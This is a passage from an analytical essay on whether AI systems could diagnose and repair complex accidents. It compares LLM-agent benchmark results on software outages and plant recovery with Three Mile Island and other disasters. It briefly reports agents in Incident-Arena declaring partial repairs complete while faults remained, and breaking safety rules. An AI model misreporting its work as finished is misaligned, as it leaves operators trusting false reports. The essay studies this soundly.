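Jung (2025), in a benchmark for engine faults, treats false alarms, missed faults, detection time and diagnostic accuracy as separate requirements. The same separation is useful for accidents, because an AI operator might notice that something is new without being able to name the failures involved, or name them without knowing what to do about them.

Noticing that something is unusual is the easiest part, and it would have added little at Three Mile Island, where the crew already knew. An open-set detector would have confirmed this without showing that the relief valve was open, because it measures how far the readings are from its training examples and doesn't identify the cause.

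Naming a fault requires more information. In zero-shot fault diagnosis, a program can name a fault it has no recordings of, but *Learning to better see the unseen* (2024) explains that it relies on experts having described that fault in advance, so its designers already know about the fault. The programs in the paired-fault experiments need examples of each fault but no description of the pair, so those experiments come closer to the problem Perrow described.

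None of these experiments tests whether the program can choose the right response. Kim and colleagues propose that a model should hand the decision to human operators when a situation falls outside its training. That is prudent, since a confident wrong answer could lead a crew to the wrong procedure. But the model would then handle the familiar accidents and leave the unfamiliar ones to the operators, whose limited comprehension it was supposed to overcome, perhaps after several minutes had been lost.

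A correct diagnosis does not settle what operators should do. Brian Mehler identified the leaking relief valve at Three Mile Island but did not ask for more water injection. Two correctly identified faults may also call for conflicting procedures. A crew using symptom-based procedures can sometimes act correctly without identifying the fault, so a program that only detects trouble could still be useful if it directed them to those procedures early.

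### Would a larger model do better?

Most of these classifiers are small and cover only one machine. Advocates of larger models argue that broad training would let a system learn the general effects of a leak or a blockage, then combine that knowledge in a plant that wasn't in its training data. *Event diagnosis method for a nuclear power plant using meta-learning* provides the strongest support. Its program trained on a simulator of one reactor design and learned how signals change over time instead of their absolute values, which differ between plants. On simulators of a different and larger design, it identified all 117 test scenarios correctly.

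In *YOTOnet*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about bearings. They trained a model on some public collections of recordings and tested it on others, using 30 different train-test splits, and concluded that a model trained once can work on many machines.

Results from a larger model are less encouraging. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built around the language model LLaMA. It takes in vibration signals, images made from them, and written descriptions of the machine and its operating conditions. Trained on ten collections of bearing recordings, it was 99.40% accurate, but its accuracy was 20.26% on one machine it had not trained on. Five labelled samples of each fault from that machine raised this to 95.63%.

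This is excellent for maintenance, because a factory can usually supply five samples, but a novel accident provides none. These three studies also changed the machine rather than the combination of faults, so they don't show whether size helps with compound faults. The best evidence on that is from Shin and colleagues' small networks, which gained 32 percentage points on unseen pairs without any more data. How a system divides up the problem clearly matters, though I would not conclude that size is useless.

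Broad training also helps because a combination that is new to one plant may already have happened at another, in which case the model doesn't have to compose anything. By 1979, a system trained on records from every Babcock & Wilcox reactor could have learned from the Davis-Besse accident what a stuck relief valve looks like, if someone had labelled the recording with the right cause.

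## How well do AI agents diagnose and repair failures now?

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as log searches or control commands, over many steps. Unlike a classifier trained on past faults, which has to name the fault from one fixed set of readings, an agent can request another reading, look something up, revise its diagnosis and try a repair.

Most of the measured evidence comes from software outages, because researchers can break a copy of an online service repeatedly. A large service consists of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that call one another, so when one fails, the errors often appear first in another. Engineers have plenty of metrics (numbers such as processor load), logs (messages the programs write) and traces (records of which program called which), but they must infer the cause from them, as the crew at Three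 Mile Island had to do from their instrument readings.

### One investigation, step by step

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent using GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model, investigated a recorded failure in an online shop. A wrong setting had cut off the shop's inventory service, so every call to it from the shopping cart failed.

1. **Alarm.** The agent learned when the trouble had occurred, but not what kind of fault it was. It looked up which records existed.
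2. **First hypothesis.** It counted failed calls and found that the cart was failing.
3. **Query.** It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections from the cart to inventory.
4. **Revision.** It turned to inventory and checked how many requests that service was handling. The number had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to 109 at the start of the fault, and then to zero.
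5. **Check.** It read inventory's own logs and looked at how the service connected to the others.
6. **Answer.** After 31 queries, it named inventory as the cause.

This was a recording, so the agent could not propose a repair and see whether it worked.

The case is harder to diagnose than it looks because inventory went quiet without reporting any errors. Two statistical programs that look for rising readings ranked inventory's request count second to last among 373. One older agent followed the chain of calls down from the alarm and stopped at the cart. Another, following a written procedure with no step for reading logs, also blamed the cart. Like the diagnostic trees of the 1970s, fixed procedures work only if somebody anticipated the kind of failure. Over 90 cases and three mid-tier models, methods that left the reasoning to the model averaged 65 to 77%, while five published agents with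 partly fixed procedures averaged 16 to 53%.

### Scores on recorded outages

Scores have risen quickly. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) gives the best original result on OpenRCA, an early test with 335 recorded failures, as about 11%. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.9% for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. On Bi and colleagues' 90 cases, drawn from eight collections including OpenRCA, Codex averaged 87.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Random guessing would score 5.5%. The cases differ, so the rise from 11% to 87% is partly due to the change of test.

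The agents are also fast. One set-up with GPT-6.1 Sol took 45 seconds per case and was right 85.6% of the time.

In most of these cases, researchers broke one component on purpose, and an agent scores if it names that component. Bi and colleagues also screened out cases with several faults, cases where the records showed no trace of the fault, and cases where the system was already misbehaving. This makes the test fairer, but it removes much of what makes a normal accident hard to diagnose. The screening would have excluded Three Mile Island for two reasons, because the accident involved several faults and a drain pipe had been hot for weeks beforehand. Older collections may be easier still. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that the simplicity of these collections may exaggerate how well diagnostic methods work.

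Agents can also be right for poor reasons. OpenRCA 2.0, which grades the chain of causes as well as the answer, found that a large share of correct answers lacked support, according to *DataTrace* (2026). In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. In such cases, the agent often stopped at a symptom that usually accompanies the fault. This shortcut can fail when the symptom has a different cause. At Three Mile Island, a full pressurizer usually meant that the reactor had plenty of water, but during the accident the pressurizer was full while the reactor was short of water.

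### Repairing a live system

An operator also has to fix the problem. ITBench, a 2025 test with 42 live outage scenarios, counts a failure as repaired when the alert clears. This is a weak standard because an alert can clear while the damage remains. Later tests check whether the service works.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 live problems, some of which come close to Perrow's idea of an accident. In one, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. This does no harm until a brief processor overload delays the replies. Every program then retries at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded, so the failure outlasts the original overload. In other problems, independent faults occur at the same time, or several parts fail for one shared reason.

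Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%, depending on the combination of agent and model. Since no combination diagnosed more than 72.6%, the one that repaired 78.5% apparently fixed some failures it had misdiagnosed, as a crew using symptom-based procedures sometimes can. When there were several faults, agents tended to draw partial conclusions. Newer models have since overtaken these three.

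*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested newer models on 20 tasks in three applications: an online shop, a business management program and a workplace messaging service. Each agent had an hour. Afterwards, hidden checks sent new traffic through the system and, depending on the task, restarted the repaired part or triggered the fault again. They also verified that the agent had not damaged data or changed settings outside its task. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

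The agents usually found something useful quickly. Half of them took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. But 12 of the 20 tasks had several faults, and on those tasks an agent often made only part of the repair:

| What the agent did | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action in the known solution | 964 | 53% |
| Some of the actions | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of the actions | 220 | 0% |

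In 549 of the 595 partial repairs, the agent found and fixed a real fault, then stopped looking and declared the job complete. Agents passed 31.4% of attempts at tasks with several faults and 47.8% of attempts at tasks with one. The two groups of tasks used different mixes of applications, so the number of faults may not explain the whole gap.

Across all 20 tasks, agents made every correct change in 1,638 attempts but passed only 59% of them. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or corrupted records. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by making another change that undid its own repair. Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%.

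Fu and colleagues cite other results in which the main weakness also comes after the diagnosis. In one study, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In a test on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### When failures keep arriving

In most tests, the agent is told that something is wrong and has one incident to handle. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removed both advantages. It introduced about 60 faults into a running service over the course of an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes, with an average of about six active at once. The agent ran every two minutes, read the alerts and decided for itself what was wrong. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

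The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. It linked 77.5% of the faults to an alert and correctly located 49.1%, but it repaired only 1.7% while they were still active. No method repaired more than 2.4%. A simple rule-based program scored 33.5, higher than all but one of the language-model agents. As faults accumulated, agents mostly wrote more reports. One agent went from about 4 reports each time it woke to more than 35, but looked up only slightly more data.

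The test gives agents 4 to 12 minutes to repair a fault. As at Three Mile Island, they must diagnose the problem before the damage is done. Most methods took a median of two to three and a half minutes to detect a fault, and those that repaired any took a median of roughly 7 to 13 minutes. Many faults had ended by then. In one run, an agent identified a faulty software version three minutes after it appeared and restored the previous one, and the service recovered. In another run with the same type of fault, a different agent found the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It restored the old version two minutes before the deadline, too late for the repair to take effect.

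These results probably understate what agents can do now. Tian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of under $8 a run, and the agents used up part of their available time by waking every two minutes. Faults also arrived much faster than in a normal working hour. One agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full test, although the shorter runs also differed from the full test in other ways.

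| Test | Faults at once | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Nearly always one | Naming the faulty component first | 88.9% |
| Clark and colleagues | One or several | Restoring a healthy service | 78.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | One or several | A safe and lasting repair within an hour | 64.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | About six | A repair before the fault ends | 2.4% |

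Agents scored lowest on the tests closest to real operation, even though *Incident-Arena* used some of the strongest models. However, the models differ from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of harder conditions.

### Process plants

A wrong command in a chemical plant can do more harm than one in an online shop, so researchers do not let a language model control the equipment directly. In Vyas, Gill and colleagues' *From Detection to Action* (2026), the model proposes a recovery and other software checks it:

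1. A monitoring program reports which fault has occurred.
2. The language model reads the relevant part of a database describing the plant and chooses a safe operating state.
3. It proposes the pump, valve or temperature settings needed to get there.
4. A simulator applies these settings to a model of the faulty plant.
5. A validator checks the result against the plant's safety limits.
6. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

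The researchers tried this on two simulated plants, running each fault ten times. One plant moved liquids between four tanks and had five possible faults: a failed pump, a weak pump, a blockage, a leak and a bad sensor. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs on this plant, and GPT-4o-mini recovered in 41. When the main pump was weak, GPT-4o-mini often chose the correct route around it but also switched the pump on.

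The other plant was a cooled tank in which chemicals react continuously. Its faults were a dirty heat exchanger, a weak pump and a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the plant in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Once the dirty heat exchanger could no longer remove enough heat, asking for more cooling had no effect. In a successful recovery, the model instead reduced the flow of chemicals into the tank, which lowered production but left less heat to remove.

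GPT-4.1-mini averaged 33 seconds per run with the tanks and 52 with the reactor. The group's companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), considers tens of seconds per decision acceptable for batch processes and slow supervision. Anything that must react within milliseconds has to stay with conventional controls. The paper also advises against using a language model where rules already cover the problem.

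These are good results for small models that are now well out of date, but the tests left out the hardest part of an accident, because the monitoring program identified the fault for the model and only one thing failed at a time. The validator also limits the agent's response to a new kind of accident, because a simulator can test a recovery only for faults that engineers have already modelled. A validator built in 1978 from the rules for Three Mile Island could well have rejected full injection because it would have filled the pressurizer, even though it would have saved the core.

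### Nuclear operation

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on the knowledge a reactor operator must have. The test used 14 past papers of the NRC's fundamentals exam, which had multiple-choice questions on reactor physics, thermodynamics and equipment, and a pass mark of 80%. The researchers chose this model because it can run on one workstation, and nuclear operators often cannot send plant information to outside companies.

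The unmodified model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. After the researchers trained it on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations and let it search government handbooks, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed 8 papers. Larger models would probably do better.

The exam covers the physics that mattered at Three Mile Island, including when water boils. It does not cover emergency procedures or a particular plant's systems, which candidates must master for other parts of the licence. It also gives candidates a complete question with four answers to choose from, while the crew at Three Mile Island had to realize that they should be asking about boiling. The licensed operators at Davis-Besse had passed their exams and still made a mistake about the pressurizer, and a model trained for the exams of the time might have learned the same mistake.

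In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model to control a reactor's power. Given a desired change in power, the model proposes how to move the control rods, and a simulator calculates the result. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of tests after training on 1,000 examples, and in 92% after training on 100,000.

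This shows that a language model can learn precise physical control from simulated examples. But the researchers tested only a single planned adjustment in a healthy reactor, not abnormal operation or faulty sensors. At Three Mile Island, the control rods were in the core within seconds, so a model that only moved rods could have done almost nothing more.

### Being right every time

Test scores usually measure how often a model succeeds on one attempt, but a plant needs an operator that succeeds every time. Bi and colleagues tested consistency by running two of their agents three times on each of the 90 outages. With GPT-6 Luna, both agents got about 69% of cases right on an average run, but only about half right on all three runs. About a third of the cases were right on some runs and wrong on others. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol was much more consistent, with mixed results on only 7 to 8%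 of cases.

Small error rates add up over a long accident. If an operator makes 20 decisions and has a 97% chance of getting each one right, the chance of making no mistakes is only 54%, if mistakes are independent. But one mistake does not have to cause an accident. The crew at Three Mile Island cut injection within minutes, and the core was destroyed because they did not correct this for hours. An AI operator that was wrong 3% of the time but noticed its mistakes could be very safe. The agents in *Incident-Arena* were weak at noticing mistakes, since they declared more than nine in ten of their partial repairs complete.

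Running several copies of a model and taking a majority vote can remove random mistakes. If each copy is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.3% of the time. But voting does not help if every copy makes the same mistake, which is called a common-cause failure.

Some errors in the outage tests did recur. The published figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol failed roughly a tenth of the cases on all three runs. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) similarly reports that, among five models tested on OpenRCA, the most common types of failure affected weaker and stronger models alike. An accident that contradicts the manuals would probably cause shared errors like these.

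### An agent that can read everything

The most hopeful argument for AI operators is that an agent can read every procedure, drawing and incident report during an accident, which no crew has time to do. At Three Mile Island, an agent with access to Michelson's analysis and the Davis-Besse report might have found them within minutes.

Huang and colleagues provide evidence that past experience helps agents diagnose failures. When they gave agents tools and notes, including lessons from earlier diagnoses of the same system, average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. Without the tools and notes, one agent blamed a slowdown on network errors because the error count had jumped the most. That count was always noisy under load, and the real cause was an overloaded processor whose reading had changed less.

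A human engineer at a large cloud company made almost the same mistake, blaming the database after seeing its sessions fall from 391 to 52. Half an hour later, colleagues reported that repairing the database had not helped, because the cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere. The engineer wrote down the lesson and solved a similar incident quickly six days later. An agent could immediately share such a lesson with every engineer in the company.

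Experience can also mislead an operator. The crew at Three Mile Island dismissed the hot drain pipe as a warning sign because the pipe was usually hot, and an agent that had read the plant's maintenance notes might have done the same. Reading all the past records helps most when an accident resembles an earlier one, but the agent still has to decide when the old explanation no longer applies.

None of these studies tests an agent on an interaction that nobody foresaw. Researchers usually choose the faults and know the answer, so even the retry storm in *SREGym* was one its designers understood. But a test that checks only whether the system recovers doesn't need a known answer. *SREGym* can already create 3,623 combinations of a fault and a component, and any two of these could be used together, giving about 6.6 million pairs. A computer could pick pairs at random, including ones whose combined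 effects no engineer had worked out.

*SRE-Marathon* comes closest to this, because a program chooses its faults from a list of 700 and lets them overlap without anyone having to plan how they will affect one another. But the test scores each fault separately and does not report which ones interacted, so the agents' very low repair rate could be due to unforeseen interactions or to having too many faults to handle at once.

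## Can simulation reveal dangerous interactions in advance?

Researchers can break a simulated reactor thousands of times to see which failures combine badly, which they can't do with a working one. They test copies of online services the same way. The possible combinations are still nearly limitless, as Perrow complained, but computers can now simulate a great many of them.

### How a digital twin works

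A digital twin is a simulation of a particular installation that its owners keep up to date with live measurements. A training simulator usually represents a plant as its designers intended it. A twin should represent the plant as it is today, with its worn pump and its leaking valve. It works in four steps:

1. A model calculates how temperatures, pressures and flows change from one moment to the next.
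2. Sensors send in live readings.
3. State estimation combines the model's prediction with the readings to estimate the plant's present condition, including quantities that no sensor measures.
4. Starting from that estimate, the program runs the model forward faster than real time, once for each action the operators might take.

A common formula for the third step is

*new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)*

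where *K* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If the two have independent errors, the best value is *K = P ÷ (P + R)*, where *P* is the square of the prediction's typical error and *R* is the square of the sensor's. Suppose the model predicts a water temperature of 300°C and is typically wrong by 2 degrees, while the sensor reads 306°C and is typically wrong by 4. Then *K* is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 301.2°C.

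Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, built a twin of a small test loop at Texas A&M University and connected it to a language model. The loop imitates a small reactor but contains no nuclear fuel. Four electric heaters warm the water, and two further loops carry the heat away. A physics program divides the fluid into 127 sections and estimates 247 quantities that have no sensor, such as the temperatures of pipe walls. (These are calculations, not extra measurements, so they do not improve observability.)

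The physics program kept pace with the loop, but forecasting has to be much faster than that. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the loop's behaviour. It simulated 345 seconds in 0.57 seconds, fast enough to compare about a hundred possible actions in a minute. In its forecast of a planned rise in power, temperatures were off by 3.15°C on average, heating power was 6.6% too high, and electric power was 42% too low. The loop does not actually generate electricity, so the researchers calculate the electric power from the heat.

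GPT-4o received the live readings and the forecast, and explained both to the operator in ordinary language. It advised moving the simulated control rod gradually to the forecast position and watching the heater temperatures. The prompt left out the electric power forecast, so GPT-4o could not have detected the error in it. The researchers also gave it impossible readings, such as negative flows, which it flagged, but they did not test it on an accident.

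A forecast also depends on the right starting point. Given the right physics, a twin of Three Mile Island with the relief valve marked as closed would have shown that the crew could safely cut injection. With the valve marked as open, it would have shown that cutting injection would let the core boil dry. The crew could have run both forecasts and seen that full injection protected the core in either case, although it would have filled the pressurizer if the valve was closed. A twin can therefore help operators choose an action before they are sure of the diagnosis.

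Engineers can also use simulation to search for dangerous combinations before a plant opens. Minutes matter during an event, but at this stage they have months and don't need live data.

### Searching for accidents before they happen

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two main forms of conventional nuclear safety analysis. In one, analysts choose a limited number of credible accidents, such as a broken pipe, and check the plant's response against fixed limits. In the other, they list as many accident sequences as they can and estimate the probability of each. Both depend on which accidents the analysts think of, and a written sequence usually fixes the order of events in advance.

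In dynamic risk assessment, engineers specify the initial faults and the range of possible delays, and a simulation calculates what fails next and when. Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, applied this method to a standard test grid with 73 connection points. They generated realistic combinations of weather, demand and power generation, then introduced 708 faults. In each, a power line short-circuited and part of the protection equipment acted late or failed. Each simulation ran until the disturbance died out or the cascade of disconnections ended.

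This took about 157,000 simulations and 400 core-hours, or about a day on a 16-core workstation or €120 of rented computing. Only about 3% of the scenarios cut off any customers. Ten of the 708 faults accounted for more than 40% of the total risk. The worst fault was on a line that served a large wind farm, and it was most dangerous when the farm's output was high and demand was low.

Small differences in timing also affected the damage. A circuit breaker in the model took between 70 and 90 milliseconds to open, and in about a fifth of the harmful scenarios, variations like this could change which device acted first or whether a device acted at all. When the researchers reran those scenarios with different timings, the amount of damage changed in about half of them. An analyst who considered only one order of events would have missed these differences, and no control-room crew could have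 followed the events as they happened.

A search that finds nothing still provides some evidence. If a fault does no harm in *N* randomly chosen conditions, we can be 95% confident that it is harmful in less than about 3 ÷ *N* of all the conditions we could have chosen. A thousand harmless runs lower that limit to 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs, or roughly 7,700 core-hours per fault at this study's speed.

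Engineers can save time by directing the search towards failure. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances and scores higher the closer the system comes to disaster. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used it on a simulated ship with automatic collision avoidance. The program steered two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. It lost points for missing the ship, with a larger penalty for wider misses, and for abrupt turns, which would have made the scenario unrealistic.

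Each training run lasted 10 million steps and took an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores. The trained program caused a collision in about 67 of 100 traffic situations. It worked without access to the code of the collision-avoidance software, which is useful when a supplier keeps that code secret. But the researchers already knew that this software handled threats one at a time instead of together, so they had not discovered a new hazard.

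Sabot and colleagues describe a drawback of steering. Early results determine where the program looks next, so if they miss a dangerous region, later runs become even less likely to find it. If one condition in a thousand is dangerous, a first batch of 1,000 random runs has a 37% chance of hitting none of the dangerous conditions. Plain random sampling was the better choice for most of the individual faults in the researchers' grid.

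Near misses are another good place to start. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that tests self-driving cars by slightly changing simulated drives that almost ended badly. It reports that one earlier tool found 19 failures in six hours and another found 50 in 1,000 simulations. The Davis-Besse event was also a near miss. If engineers had simulated it with the reactor near full power and the leak going unnoticed for longer, they would have seen something very close to Three Mile Island, provided that their simulator modeled the physics correctly.

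Simulation may also produce failures that would not happen in reality. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) repeats each failure in three different simulators and accepts it only if it occurs in all three. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. It could also remove a real hazard that only one simulator models correctly, so the rejected cases are worth checking.

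*An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) reports finding several previously unknown failures in a patient-monitoring system by testing it on simulated patients and adjusting the tests along the way. This is a success for simulation, though the system is far simpler than a reactor.

The best argument for automated search is that engineers have to define only the harm, such as an uncovered reactor core or a collision, not the route to it. A program can then find a route that nobody imagined. This answers much of Perrow's complaint about limitless combinations, because a search can find some of the bad ones without trying them all. However, it can find only routes that are possible in the simulation model.

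### Oil through a shaft seal

The accident aboard the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis is a good test of simulation because its physics was understood. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the accident in letters to the authorities responsible for the Mississippi River. According to *Safety Recommendation(s) M-78-45 through -52* (1978), the ship struck a sunken barge below New Orleans on 22 July 1977 while carrying 48,741 long tons of crude oil. Within minutes, oil leaked through the pump room into the engine room and caught fire. The fire spread to the living quarters through a door that someone had tied open. All 35 people on board escaped, and the damage came to about $6 million.

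A simulation of the ship's voyage would have had to include the sunken barge to reveal the danger. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) M-78-53 through -55* (1978) reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers searched for the wreck in July 1974 and again after the accident, but could not find it with its normal equipment. A hired company later located it with a magnetometer, where it had been reported sunk in January 1974. A simulation based on the Corps's 1974 survey would have left out the wreck.

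A designer would not have needed the barge, however, because a ship can hit many things. The useful question was what would happen if the bottom opened at any given point. To answer it, the simulation would have needed:

- the layout of the ship, showing that the damaged tank was next to the pump room
- the seal around the pump shaft, treated as a place where oil could pass through the wall
- the effect of heat on the oil
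- sources of sparks in the engine room
- doors in the positions where crews actually leave them

A diagram of the cargo system would show that the shaft turns a pump, but not that it passes through a hole in a wall. If the model included the seal as a hole, the search would be easy. With 50 possible positions for the gash and at most one of 20 doors open, there would be only 1,050 cases to run.

Engineers could add such paths by rule, for instance by simulating a leak wherever a pipe, cable or shaft passes through a wall. Someone would then have to review many harmless or unlikely leaks. The review would probably be worthwhile on a tanker, because the remedy is cheap. The NTSB recommended gastight walls between cargo pumps and anything that could ignite vapour, with seals around the shafts to prevent ignition.

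The end of the accident is harder to simulate. *Normal Accidents* describes how a trained fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three nearly empty gas cylinders stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the crew retreated, believing that the oil was still producing explosive gas. A twin could have warned them only if somebody had recorded where the cylinders were. Ships and plants are full of objects that people move around, and few of those objects have sensors.

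### A fuselage that passed its tests

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the aircraft, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. Downer (2010) uses the accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster* to argue that some failures are unavoidable for a different reason than the one Perrow gave.

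The fuselage had a fail-safe design. Metal straps divided its skin into panels 10 inches square. If the skin tore, the straps were supposed to redirect the crack so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin opened as planned. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its design life, without producing a major crack.

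Flight 243's aircraft differed from the test section. It was 19 years old and had always operated in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had bonded poorly, and salt water had seeped in and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivets, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

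Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical belief proves wrong although people had good reasons to hold it. The differences from a normal accident matter for simulation:

| Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|
| Small failures combine in an unexpected way | A well-founded belief about the technology is wrong |
| More likely where interactions are complex and coupling is tight | More likely where the design is new |
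| The same accident is unlikely to happen again | The same accident will probably happen again until engineers find the cause |
| Teaches engineers little about their materials and parts | Forces engineers to revise their theories |

To predict the accident, a simulation would have had to include poor bonding, corrosion, age, and a correct account of the way many small cracks join. A model without these would still have matched the blade test and the pressure test, because those tests rested on the same assumptions as the model. Simulating millions of flights would have made its builders more confident without revealing the danger. Three simulators built on the same theory of metal fatigue would have agreed on a wrong prediction.

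Downer may overstate how unforeseeable the accident was. The industry already knew that imperfections in some early 737 fuselages caused the skin to crack, and the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which the airline said met every requirement. Someone simulating an ageing 737 could have tested what poor bonding would do in salt air. It is much less certain that the simulation would have predicted the effect correctly, since engineers told Downer's sources that even their best fatigue calculations for real aircraft were little more than informed guesses.

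He also treats Three Mile Island as a normal accident that did not change what engineers knew about valves, pipes or lights. That is true of those parts, but the manufacturer had misunderstood the physics of the leak, so the accident was partly epistemic by his own definition. If a simulator had contained the same mistake, testing every combination of stuck valves in it would not have revealed the accident.

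### Learning from the gap between prediction and measurement

Supporters of digital twins can reasonably reply that mistakes in a one-off design study go uncorrected, while a twin constantly makes predictions, some of which don't match the plant's behaviour. Lim and colleagues suggest using these differences to detect abnormal behaviour. They can expose an error in the model as well as a fault in the plant, even if engineers had not suspected the error.

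Aloha supports this reply more than it first appears to. The test section did not represent Flight 243 because it did not share that aircraft's age, climate or workmanship, and a twin is meant to follow one machine through its own history. If inspectors had measured the cracks along the rivets on old aircraft and compared them with the predicted sizes, they might have discovered before the accident that the belief in slow growth was wrong.

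The gap helps only if it becomes clear before the damage is irreversible. In the earlier example, the model was typically wrong by 2 degrees and the sensor by 4, so a healthy plant would often show a gap of 4 or 5 degrees. An alarm set to ignore these ordinary errors might sound only when the gap reached 13 degrees. If a fault widened the gap by one degree a minute, the alarm would sound after 13 minutes, which is soon enough if damage takes an hour but too late if it takes ten minutes. A more accurate model would shorten the wait. Lowering the threshold would too, but it would cause more false alarms.

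| Accident | What the model might have lacked | Where a gap could have appeared | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Boiling that raises the pressurizer level | Level rising while pressure fell, within minutes | Nearly two hours before the fuel began to rupture |
| Dauntless Colocotronis | A leak through the shaft seal | Oil or vapour in the pump room, given a sensor there | Minutes |
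| Aloha 243 | Corrosion, and small cracks joining | Crack sizes at inspections, if anyone measured them | Possibly years, then almost none once the cracks joined |

Three Mile Island was the only case in which the ordinary instruments showed the gap with plenty of time left. Even there, a digital twin using the manufacturer's physics would have shown only that something did not fit, and operators would still have had to decide whether the problem was in the plant or the model.

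Engineers can also use the gap between a model's predictions and the actual measurements to update the model. This matters most for the fast approximate models that make forecasting possible, because they can become unreliable when conditions change. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) describes one such model, trained on 8,410 seconds of records from a test loop with the main parts of a pressurized water reactor. The model used the last 60 seconds of readings to predict the next 10 seconds. The researchers then tested it in two new situations, one with an added heat pipe that gave heat a new way out and one with an operating schedule that was not in the training records.

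A model that stayed fixed had an average error of 7.06 across 77 quantities in mixed units and exceeded the warning level for error 56.8% of the time. In the best-performing version, language-model agents examined the errors and proposed replacement models. Fixed rules allowed a replacement only if it reduced the average error without making the worst errors larger. The replacements lowered the average error to 5.72 and the share of time above the warning level to 35.8%. They also did better than the original on the old records, so they had not lost accuracy on normal operation. But there were only six test runs, and large errors remained, especially in the flow rates.

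The checks are there because a model that updates too readily can learn from a broken sensor. It can also learn from a developing fault. If a valve leaks a little more each week, the model will start to predict the leak, and the difference between predictions and readings that should have revealed it will disappear. A twin that kept updating at Three Mile Island would have learned to predict the drain pipe's high temperature, just as the crew came to accept it as normal. An older copy kept running for comparison could still have shown the discrepancy.

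## Does automatic response at machine speed loosen or tighten coupling?

An AI operator that acts on its own could respond to a failure in seconds. Suppose a plant suffers irreversible damage ten minutes after a failure begins, and its crew needs eight minutes to detect the failure, diagnose it and act. The crew has two minutes to spare, while a machine that does the same job in one minute has nine, which it can use to check the diagnosis or try a second remedy. This extra time is slack, so a faster operator loosens the coupling without any change to the plant.

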